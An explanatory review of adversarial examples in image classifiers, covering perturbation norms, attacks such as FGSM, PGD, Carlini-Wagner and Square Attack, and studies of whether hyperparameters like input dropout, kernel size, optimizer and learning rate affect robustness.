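# Hyperparameter tuning and adversarial examples: how far model settings can reduce vulnerability, and why they do not remove it

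## Adversarial examples, model settings and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. In the best-known cases, a deep neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in deep image classifiers in 2013. The general problem is older. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past simple filters.

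The developer of a neural network chooses its settings, or hyperparameters, before training. These include the learning rate and the size of the filters that scan an image. If some choices gave better resistance to adversarial examples than others, a developer could gain that resistance with little extra work. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, tested this on a small network and concluded that the choices matter but cannot prevent adversarial examples on their own. How much they matter depends a good deal on what counts as an adversarial example and how resistance is measured.

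### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a greyscale image, the input is a vector, a list with one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so their vectors have 784 numbers. The vector for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for networks that sort images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, has about 268,000. The length of the vector is the dimension of the input, and each image is a point in a space of that many dimensions.

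The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. An image near the boundary gets the same label as one far from it on the same side, so the label alone doesn't show whether a small change to the image would change the label.

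### The budget and the norm

An attacker adds a change δ to an original image x, whose correct class is y, to get x′ = x + δ. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y, the size of δ is at most ε, and every entry of x′ lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

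The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. For example, an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), could be perturbed by adding δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- The l0 norm counts the altered pixels: 2.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

Adding 0.1 to all four pixels instead raises the l0 norm to 4 but lowers the l2 norm to 0.2 and the l∞ norm to 0.1. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.1 may make this change but not the previous one. If the budget is instead an l0 limit of two pixels, only the previous change is allowed.

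An l2 figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image. Changing every entry by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 2.8 on an MNIST digit and about 52 on the 299-pixel colour photograph. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, but acknowledge that none is a perfect measure. For example, sliding a photograph one pixel to the left can change most of its entries without anyone noticing.

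### What counts as an error

The definition above compares the new label with the correct class of the original image. Other authors compare it with something else. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for x and c(x) the true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

- **Changed prediction:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The label differs from the one the classifier gave the original.
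- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The label is wrong for the altered input.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The label is wrong for the original input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original correctly and the change does not alter the true class. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation budget, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

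The two definitions can also give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are random strings of bits, with rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule names 5 bits and the learned rule names 100. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, according to their formulas, so the rule looks very robust under the changed-prediction definition. But six flips always suffice under the error-region definition. The attacker usually needs only to set the true rule's five bits to 1, which makes the right answer yes while the learned rule still returns no.

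A perfect classifier has no error region, so it has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition. It can still have many under the other two definitions, because an attacker who pushes an input across the true boundary changes the prediction, even though the new prediction is correct. This matters for the proofs that adversarial examples must exist. Many of them rely on concentration of measure (the tendency, in many high-dimensional spaces, for nearly all points to lie close to any large set), but a proof about the error region does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

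Burkard and Lagesse's definition of an adversarial example requires the altered input to still belong to its original class. In experiments, researchers rarely check this image by image and instead rely on a small ε to guarantee it. This fails when ε is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey, which makes its original class impossible to identify.

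### How the attacks work

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can use them to compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the network's error score changes when each pixel changes slightly.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

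x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss and θ the weights. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point inside the budget. At each step, it moves each pixel by a small amount α according to the sign of the gradient, then clips the result back if it has left the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under the one-step attack but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

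Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and in its l2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · g(x + δ),

where g measures how far the target class's logit trails the highest of the others and reaches zero once the target class catches up. If λ is too small the attack never leaves the correct class; if it is too large, the search rushes to the wrong class and overshoots. The attack therefore runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for one value of λ, adjusts λ by binary search, tries again some 20 times, and keeps the closest success. A change of variables keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1 throughout.

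An attacker without the target network's weights can train a substitute, attack it, and send the resulting images to the target. These transfer-based attacks work because different networks often make the same mistakes, but they are usually weaker than attacks run directly on the target. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when they ran it on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when they ran it on an independently trained copy and transferred the images. Any white-box method can be used to attack the substitute. Carlini and Wagner's method has a parameter for producing images that transfer, which makes the search continue until the substitute is confidently wrong.

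Query-based attacks send inputs to the target and use its outputs, which are either the scores for all classes or, in a harder version, just the final label. Square Attack needs the scores. Its l∞ version begins by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifting the colour values in each up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it so that nearly every pixel there is again plus or minus ε from the original, and queries the network. The attack keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search ends at the first misclassification or at the query limit, which is 10,000 in the standard schedule. Because it uses no gradients, Square Attack can expose networks whose apparent robustness comes only from gradients that mislead the attacker.

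AutoAttack is a suite that combines white-box attacks with Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack in the suite fails on it.

### Settings of the network and settings of training

Some hyperparameters describe the network itself and determine which functions it can represent. Kernel size is the width of the small filters that slide across the image, depth is the number of layers, and the activation function is the non-linear step after a layer, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Other hyperparameters describe how training adjusts the weights, and they influence which of those functions the network ends up learning. The learning rate scales each update, momentum carries part of the previous update into the next, batch size is the number of examples used for each update, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the optimizer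 is the rule that turns gradients into updates.

The training data is a separate choice. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on unaltered examples. The objective does not include the loss at nearby points, where an attacker searches.

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues write this as min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where the attacker chooses the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that maximises the loss L, and the developer chooses the weights θ that minimise the expected value of that maximum loss.

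In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, an early form of adversarial training, which mixed clean and altered digits, cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training has its own settings (the budget, the number of attack steps and the size of each step), and its results can also depend on the network's settings, such as its size. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input.

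### Robust accuracy and adversarial distance

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack with a fixed budget, which limits how much the attack can change each input. Adversarial distance, which is measured without a fixed budget, is the size of the smallest change found that causes the intended misclassification, usually averaged over many images.

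A made-up example with four images shows how the two can conflict. The table gives each image's adversarial distance before and after a defence.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| After | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The average has risen by a quarter. An attacker with an unlimited budget still succeeds on all four images, so robust accuracy is zero both before and after the defence. With a budget of 1.6, it stays at 50% because the defence helped only the images that were already hard to attack. With a budget of 2.75, it rises from 25% to 50%.

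Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, with and without the defence. With the defence, the mean l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, again by a quarter, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner judged that the defence added almost no value. That seems fair for a method presented as a way to stop attacks, but the increases in distance are real gains that the success rate alone does not show.

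The distance also depends on which wrong class the attack targets. On the undefended MNIST network, the average distance was 1.36 for the easiest wrong class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. Burkard and Lagesse use the targeted l2 version of the same attack, so their distances can be compared with one another but not with those from untargeted attacks.

Both measures can overstate robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a measured distance to the nearest adversarial example is an upper limit on the true minimum distance. Proofs that no adversarial example exists within some distance avoid this problem, but Carlini and Wagner note that they are much harder to obtain in practice.

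### Two senses of removing adversarial examples

A developer who claims to have removed adversarial examples may mean that none exist within a fixed distance ε of the test images. The claim is precise and sometimes provable, but it depends on the choice of ε. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with an l∞ budget of 0.3, resisted attacks well up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

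The stronger claim is that no adversarial examples exist at any distance too small to change the true class. No single ε can express this, because the distance at which one digit becomes another varies from image to image. For example, a 3 needs only a few strokes to become an 8 but much larger changes to become a 4. If ε is small enough to preserve the true class of every image, many images will have adversarial examples just outside it. A larger ε will include, for some images, points whose true class has changed, where keeping the old label would be a mistake. A classifier would meet the stronger claim only if its boundary matched the true one everywhere around the data, and nobody can specify the true boundary for natural images.

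## Changing network settings one at a time in ordinary training

Burkard and Lagesse tested whether choices that developers must make anyway, such as kernel size, activation function and optimizer, are enough on their own to change how much an attacker must alter an image before the network misclassifies it. All their networks had ordinary training, and each differed from a common baseline in one setting. They knew of no earlier work that had compared settings in this way. The measurements come from Burkard's 2017 master's thesis, which has the same tables.

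### The baseline and the attack

The baseline was LeNet, an early and very small convolutional network for reading digits. It had two convolution layers, which slid 5×5 filters over their input one pixel at a time (a stride of 1). A max-pooling layer after each one shrank the output by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 square. A fully connected, or dense, layer of 500 units followed. The network used ReLU activations, and its optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which applies one learning rate to all the weights.

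Burkard and Lagesse attacked only networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, because they considered less accurate ones unusable for comparison. This excluded one setting, a penalty on large activations, because no network trained with it reached 98%.

The attack was Carlini and Wagner's targeted l2 search at a confidence of zero, which looks for images that the network only just assigns to the target class. Because running it on many images for every network would have taken too long, Burkard and Lagesse attacked 100 images of each digit on the baseline and kept the one whose distance was closest to the average for that digit. They compared the networks using these ten images, attacking each one with every other digit as the target.

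Two networks with identical settings still differ a little, because training begins from random weights. To measure this variation, Burkard and Lagesse trained 100 baseline LeNets and found a mean adversarial distance of 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across networks. They rated each setting's impact by how much the mean distance varied across its tested values. A spread of three to five standard deviations counted as low impact, five to seven as medium, and more than seven as high.

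### Most changes made the network easier to attack

The table gives the mean distance for the settings with medium or high impact. The percentages compare each with the baseline.

| Setting | Value | Mean distance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 2.28 | |
| Input dropout | 10% | 2.37 | +4% |
| | 30% | 2.51 | +10% |
| | 50% | 2.63 | +15% |
| Activation | Sigmoid | 2.26 | −1% |
| | Tanh | 2.14 | −6% |
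| | Linear | 1.91 | −16% |
| Kernel size | 6×6 | 2.26 | −1% |
| | 2×2 | 2.05 | −10% |
| Pooling size | 3×3 | 2.18 | −4% |
| | 6×6 | 1.84 | −19% |
| Stride | 2 | 1.60 | −30% |
| Optimizer | AdaDelta | 2.27 | 0% |
| | Adam | 2.16 | −5% |
| | RMSProp | 1.98 | −13% |

Only input dropout raised the distance by more than chance would. It blanks out a random share of the pixels each time the network sees a training image, and is switched off when the network is in use. At 50%, it raised the mean distance by 15%, from 2.28 to 2.63, the largest gain in the study. If the change were spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each would shift by 9.4% of the range from black to white instead of 8.1%. Defensive distillation had raised the distance more, by a quarter, on Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network.

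The other settings were graded high-impact because they made the network more vulnerable. A stride of 2 cut the distance by almost a third, and 6×6 pooling cut it by almost a fifth. Both make the network discard more of the detail about where each stroke lies. A linear activation, which removes the non-linear step, also did badly. Apart from input dropout, no alternative in the table was much better than the standard LeNet settings, so a developer who started from them could gain little by changing any other setting and risked making the network much more vulnerable.

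Burkard and Lagesse found that the method of setting the initial weights, the number of dense layers, momentum and penalties on large weights had no significant effect. The number of filters, the number of hidden units, the batch size, the loss function and dropout on the dense layer had a small effect.

Burkard and Lagesse suggest that the helpful settings reduce overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Dropout fits this idea well, since training on digits with half their pixels missing in effect adds images from outside the original data. The other results fit it poorly. Penalties on large weights are a standard remedy for overfitting, but they had no effect. Burkard and Lagesse also describe pooling as a guard against overfitting, yet larger pooling squares reduced the distance. They found it odd that the size and number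 of the dense layers mattered so little.

### Old adversarial images failed on the tuned network, but new ones worked

Burkard and Lagesse next built a network from the best value of each setting: 40% dropout on the input, 10% on the dense layer, 6×6 kernels, 2×2 pooling, a stride of 1 and ReLU. Its mean distance was 2.58. A network with 40% input dropout and no other change had reached 2.57, so the remaining choices added almost nothing.

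Burkard and Lagesse also tested the tuned network on adversarial images made for the baseline. Of the images made at a confidence of zero, as few as 2% fooled it. But when they ran the attack afresh on the tuned network, they again found adversarial images, at an average distance of 2.58.

The two results are compatible because an image made at zero confidence lies only just past the baseline's decision boundary. Suppose that, in the direction of the attack, the baseline's boundary is 2.28 away from an image and the tuned network's is 2.30 away. The old adversarial image falls short of the new boundary, so the attack fails. An attacker who can target the tuned network directly needs to push just 0.02 further. The 2% figure therefore shows that the two boundaries rarely coincide, but it is very weak evidence of how far apart they are.

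Burkard and Lagesse report no control test on a second LeNet with the baseline settings. Many of the images might have failed to fool it too, since its boundary would also have differed slightly. But the success rate stayed fairly low at medium confidence settings, which push the images further past the boundary, so some of the tuned network's advantage over an attacker who has only the baseline may be real.

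### How much weight the first study can bear

The 100 baseline networks are the best part of the design because they make it very unlikely that the effect of 50% input dropout, almost 12 standard deviations, came from a lucky training run. But all 100 were tested on the same ten digits, so the standard deviation of 0.03 reflects differences between training runs, not between images, and the effect may not hold for other images. A setting that moved the boundary away from these ten digits and towards others would still look like an improvement. Burkard and Lagesse also trained only one network for each changed setting, so it is unknown whether networks with dropout vary as little as the baseline networks.

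Because the standard deviation is small, a setting can be graded "high impact" without making an attack much harder. Seven standard deviations come to 0.21, or about 9% of the baseline distance. Burkard and Lagesse acknowledge that the practical benefit may be less promising than the statistics. They recommend using the better settings as a common baseline for future research and advise against relying on them as a defence.

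The study's summary table contradicts its measurements in two places. It lists smaller kernels as increasing the distance, but the distance fell steadily from 2.26 with 6×6 kernels to 2.05 with 2×2. It also lists a stride of 1 as giving a lower distance, but the lowest distance in the study came from a stride of 2. The discussion and conclusion match the measurements, so these are probably wording errors. Still, anyone who took settings from the table would choose the wrong kernel size and stride.

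The use of MNIST is a further limitation because even simple methods classify its digits well. Burkard and Lagesse left open whether other datasets and larger networks would respond the same way.

### A larger follow-up disagrees, but its measurements are noisy

Hulderson (2021) studied that question in his master's thesis, *Adversarial Example Resistant Hyperparameters and Deep Learning Networks*, supervised by Lagesse. He tested LeNet and two much larger networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on five datasets: MNIST, clothing images in the same format, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and hand signs. He used Carlini and Wagner's attack and a variant of it, the elastic-net attack, which gave 30 combinations of network, dataset and attack.

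Hulderson favours smaller kernels and larger pooling squares, the reverse of the earlier study's advice. On LeNet with MNIST and Carlini and Wagner's attack, a combination both studies tested, 6×6 pooling raised the mean distance from 1.24 to 6.45, whereas in 2019 it had lowered the distance by 19%. Input dropout, the earlier study's one success, had a noticeable effect in only three of the 30 combinations, none involving LeNet.

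Hulderson's failure to find a benefit from input dropout is only weak evidence against the first study, because his baseline was unstable. His LeNets on MNIST had a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 2.28 and 0.03 in the earlier work. The full benefit of input dropout in 2019 was a rise of 0.35, which would be about half a standard deviation in Hulderson's results and practically impossible to detect.

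Hulderson's thesis also shows noise in results for identical settings. ReLU, zero initial biases, 2×2 pooling and a batch size of 128 were all defaults for his LeNet, so the results he lists under each of them describe the same configuration. Their mean distances on MNIST are 0.47, 1.32, 1.08 and 1.86, which differ by up to a factor of four. Hulderson reports that a batch size of 128 gave the largest improvement on the clothing and traffic-sign images, but that improvement also comes from comparing the default network with its own average.

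The difference on pooling is harder to attribute to chance, since 6.45 is about seven standard deviations above Hulderson's baseline. However, the distance rises unevenly, at 2.65 with 3×3 squares, 5.88 with 4×4 and 2.78 with 5×5. Hulderson trained with the Adam optimizer by default and sometimes used early stopping or a learning-rate schedule, while Burkard and Lagesse used SGD. Any of these could interact with pooling, but neither study tests this.

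Hulderson recommends two settings above all others, and they produced his most dramatic results. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, which maps every value to between 0 and 1, gave a mean distance of 168 on MNIST. Starting all the biases (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums) at one instead of zero gave 65. In the first study, the sigmoid had made no difference.

Distances this large suggest that something went wrong with the attack. If pixel values span a range of one, as they did in the earlier study, two 784-pixel MNIST images can be at most 28 apart (the square root of 784), so no valid image could be at a distance of 168. That distance would be possible on a 0–255 scale, but the baseline's 1.24 would then mean an implausibly small change of about 0.04 grey levels per pixel. Hulderson suggests that the sigmoid's small derivatives may keep the attack from finding a useful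 gradient. Both of his attacks rely on gradients, so Square Attack, which needs none, would have been a good check.

His explanation for the biases is different. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient and may never recover, and a positive starting bias could keep more units active. In a small test, as the number of hidden units increased from 100 to 2,000, the distance rose when the biases began at one and stayed flat or fell slightly when they began at zero. The trend fits his explanation, but it doesn't show that the attack was working properly on these networks.

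### Architecture can matter more than the LeNet results suggest

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) provides much broader evidence on network layouts. It uses NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of image classifiers made for research on automated architecture search. Every network in the catalogue has the same outer frame and repeats a small cell. The cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, an unchanged copy of the input, or nothing. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are really different.

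All the networks had the same ordinary training for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, so differences between them come mostly from the architecture. Jung and colleagues attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method, two versions of PGD and Square Attack, at l∞ budgets starting at a tenth of a grey level on the 0–255 scale. They did this on three datasets, for a total of 19,398 trained networks.

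Among networks with the same number of weights, mean robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%, so the choice of operations alone could double it. This can't be compared directly with the 15% gain in adversarial distance on LeNet, because the measures differ, but it suggests that varying a single setting around one old design understates how much architecture can affect robustness. The figures are also the extremes of a very large set of designs, and a developer would have to find the best one to benefit from it.

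The attack also affects which design is best. When Jung and colleagues varied only the budget of one attack, the rankings of the architectures agreed fairly well, but they agreed less well between different attacks. They also tested a quick way to predict robustness without running any attack. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each class score changes with each pixel. Networks whose scores change slowly should be harder to fool. Across all 6,466 designs, this method predicted the rankings well for small attack budgets but not for larger ones, probably because the Jacobian describes the network only very close to the image. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) points out that an architecture that does well in ordinary training may also lose its advantage under adversarial training.

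### Depth, width and initialization

Studies disagree on whether deeper networks are more robust. Burkard and Lagesse found that varying the number of dense layers from one to five had no significant effect. Hulderson concluded that deeper networks are generally more robust, based on the mean distance on MNIST under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was 1.2 for LeNet, 10.3 for VGG16 and 18.7 for ResNet-50. But these networks differ in much more than depth, and Hulderson notes that comparing different depths of the same architecture would be a better test. His ResNet-50s also averaged 88% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 99% for the other two networks. Under the elastic-net attack, VGG16 had a larger distance than the deeper ResNet-50.

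elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, came to the opposite conclusion for a different kind of data. In a draft circulated for comment, they tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect malicious internet traffic, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. The average attack success rate rose with every added layer, for all three attacks they used. ReLU networks were less vulnerable than tanh or ELU networks at every depth, and 50% dropout made no significant difference.

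The results for ReLU and tanh agree in direction with the LeNet measurements. The dropout result doesn't establish how input dropout affects robustness on images, because traffic records have no spatial structure and a blanked-out feature is not much like a missing piece of a digit. elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that a shallow ReLU network with few features can replace adversarial training. However, all three of their attacks use gradients, so a low success rate could mean either that adversarial examples are farther from the original inputs or that the gradients are less helpful in finding them.

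There is less evidence on width. Burkard and Lagesse varied the dense layer from 100 to 500 units and the convolution layers from 32 and 64 filters to 512 and 1,024. Distance changed only slightly, with more filters helping a little. Hulderson found an increase with width only when the biases started at one, and this result depends on the same doubtful distances as his other results for that setting.

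Initialization seems to matter little as long as the biases start near zero. The 100 baseline LeNets in the first study had nearly identical mean distances, and four different schemes for drawing the initial weights made no significant difference. The fully connected networks used for comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also varied only slightly in clean and adversarial accuracy between random starts. Only Hulderson's LeNets varied widely, which is a reason to suspect his measurements before concluding that random starts matter.

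### Optimizers

The optimizer results surprised Burkard and Lagesse because an optimizer changes neither the data nor the functions the network can represent. But two networks with the same accuracy can have different decision boundaries between the training images.

SGD with momentum gave the largest mean distance, 2.28. The other six optimizers all adapt the update size for each weight, and five of them did worse: Adamax (2.19), Adam (2.16), AdaGrad (2.12), Nadam (2.04) and RMSProp (1.98). AdaDelta nearly matched SGD at 2.27, so adaptive updates can't fully explain the lower distances. Hulderson's thesis adds little evidence, because the optimizer had a noticeable effect in only three of his 30 combinations, and one of those was Adam on LeNet, his default.

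These comparisons could also reflect how long and how fast each network trained. Burkard and Lagesse note that Adam and AdaGrad reached high accuracy sooner than SGD, and each network trained only until it reached at least 98% accuracy. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each optimizer, since the same rate can be too low for one and too high for another. They don't list the learning rate among the settings they varied. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) later varied it systematically on a larger network, along with weight decay, momentum and batch size.

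## Why the best learning rate depends on the attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Pascal Zimmer and Ghassan Karame found that lowering the learning rate makes a network more robust to transfer-based attacks but less robust to query-based ones. They trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, it classified almost no images correctly under a transfer-based attack and 26% under a query-based one. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it classified 48% correctly under the transfer-based attack and 13% under the query-based one.

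The proposed explanation is based on smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. On this account, a low learning rate lets training settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, and the loss then also curves sharply as the image changes. This helps an attacker who can query the network, because a smaller change to the image is enough to fool it, but it hinders an attacker who has only a substitute, because the substitute's gradients become a poor guide to the target's. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

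### From training settings to sharpness

SGD with momentum and weight decay repeats three calculations:

gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇L(θₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λθₜ

vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the batch's average gradient plus the weight-decay term, and v for the update. The settings are the batch size B, the weight decay λ, the momentum μ and the learning rate η. Momentum lengthens the steps. If g stayed constant, v would grow to g/(1 − μ), which is 10g at μ = 0.9 and 100g at μ = 0.99. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy.

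A toy model with one weight, θ, shows how the learning rate limits sharpness. Its loss is ½sθ², a valley with curvature s and its lowest point at zero. The gradient is sθ, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − ηs. If ηs is greater than 2, the weight overshoots the bottom and lands further away each time. Training can therefore settle only in valleys where s is below 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 at 0.0001. A low learning rate permits sharp valleys, but it doesn't follow that training will end up in one.

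In a real network, sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Zimmer and Karame cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate when every update used the whole training set. Later work they cite found that this held approximately for small batches. Other studies they cite found that a higher ratio η/B tends to lower sharpness, and linked the product ηλ to an implicit penalty on the Jacobian.

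In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to the same training loss with batches of 16 to 2,048 images. As batch size increased, sharpness rose from 0.64 to 80. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 77% and 79%, but accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, at an l∞ budget of 0.02, fell from 30% to 4%. Almost all of the change came at batch sizes above 64.

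Changing the learning rate or the batch size alone also changes their ratio, η/B. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) responded to Yao and colleagues by training networks with a constant ratio, and found that this improved generalization. In later experiments (2020), they found momentum more effective when they varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate than when they kept the ratio constant.

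### From the weights to the image

An attacker changes the image, not the weights, so sharpness in the weights matters only if it carries over to the input. A linear layer computes Wx, so adding δ to the image changes the output by Wδ, and some change to the weights would have the same effect. If the loss is flat under that change to the weights, it is also flat under the change to the image. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) give this argument as an intuition in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* and warn that it oversimplifies networks with non-linear layers.

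Zimmer and Karame assume that the largest Hessian eigenvalue with respect to the weights rises and falls with the largest one with respect to the input. They tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images by varying the learning rate, and curvature with respect to the input did rise as the learning rate fell. They did not repeat the test for weight decay, momentum or batch size.

One kind of curvature can change while the other stays the same. Yao and colleagues give the example of a squared error (θx − y)², whose curvature is 2x² with respect to the weight θ and 2θ² with respect to the input x. If x = 1, increasing the weight from 1 to 10 raises the curvature in the input from 2 to 200, while the curvature in the weight stays at 2.

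Their measurements also conflict with the proposed chain. On test images, the network trained with batches of 512 had less than half the input curvature of the one trained with batches of 32 (100 versus 235), and less than half the gradient norm. It should have been harder to fool, but its accuracy under attack was 13%, compared with 31% for the other. The measurement method may be part of the reason. Yao and colleagues computed the second derivative exactly at each image. The class scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so this method misses nearby places where two linear pieces meet and the gradient jumps. Measuring how much the gradient changes over a short distance would capture them.

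Walter and colleagues tried to prove the intuition. They derived a radius around each image within which the loss should stay nearly constant if it is flat at the network's last layer. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the derivation fails because it treats the gradient as zero on every training example, when training has only made the average gradient zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. The three gradients then cancel, but none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the limit given by the published formula. The term missing from the formula also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of five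 CIFAR-10 ResNets by up to 0.3% of their length, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone in all 10,240 combinations of network and image.

Even without the disputed proof, Walter and colleagues' work suggests that a flat loss around an image doesn't show that the network's label for it is correct. Their formula for sharpness at the last layer includes the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives each class. With two classes, this sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident, whether or not it is right. In their experiments, gradient-based attacks often moved images out of sharp regions and into large flat ones where the network was confidently wrong.

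Sharpness-aware minimization offers a more direct test of whether flatness helps. This training method perturbs the weights at each step, but not the images, to find a solution where the loss stays low despite the perturbation. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that it made networks more robust than standard training did, with no loss of clean accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same benefit. Wei and colleagues recommend the method as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation, but only under certain requirements.

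Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatness and robustness are also correlated among adversarially trained networks. However, they measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, so their result is limited evidence about how ordinary training settings affect robustness. There is fairly good evidence that flatter solutions resist direct attacks, but weaker evidence that they do so by lowering the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

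### How curvature affects a direct attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved a relation between input curvature and the smallest change that fools a classifier. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss at the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, and u the unit vector in the direction of that greatest curvature. The smallest successful perturbation r* then satisfies

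c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ c/|gᵀu|.

The theorem covers two classes and distances in the l2 norm. It requires that the image starts on the correct side of the boundary, that ν is not negative, and that a quadratic function describes the loss near the image.

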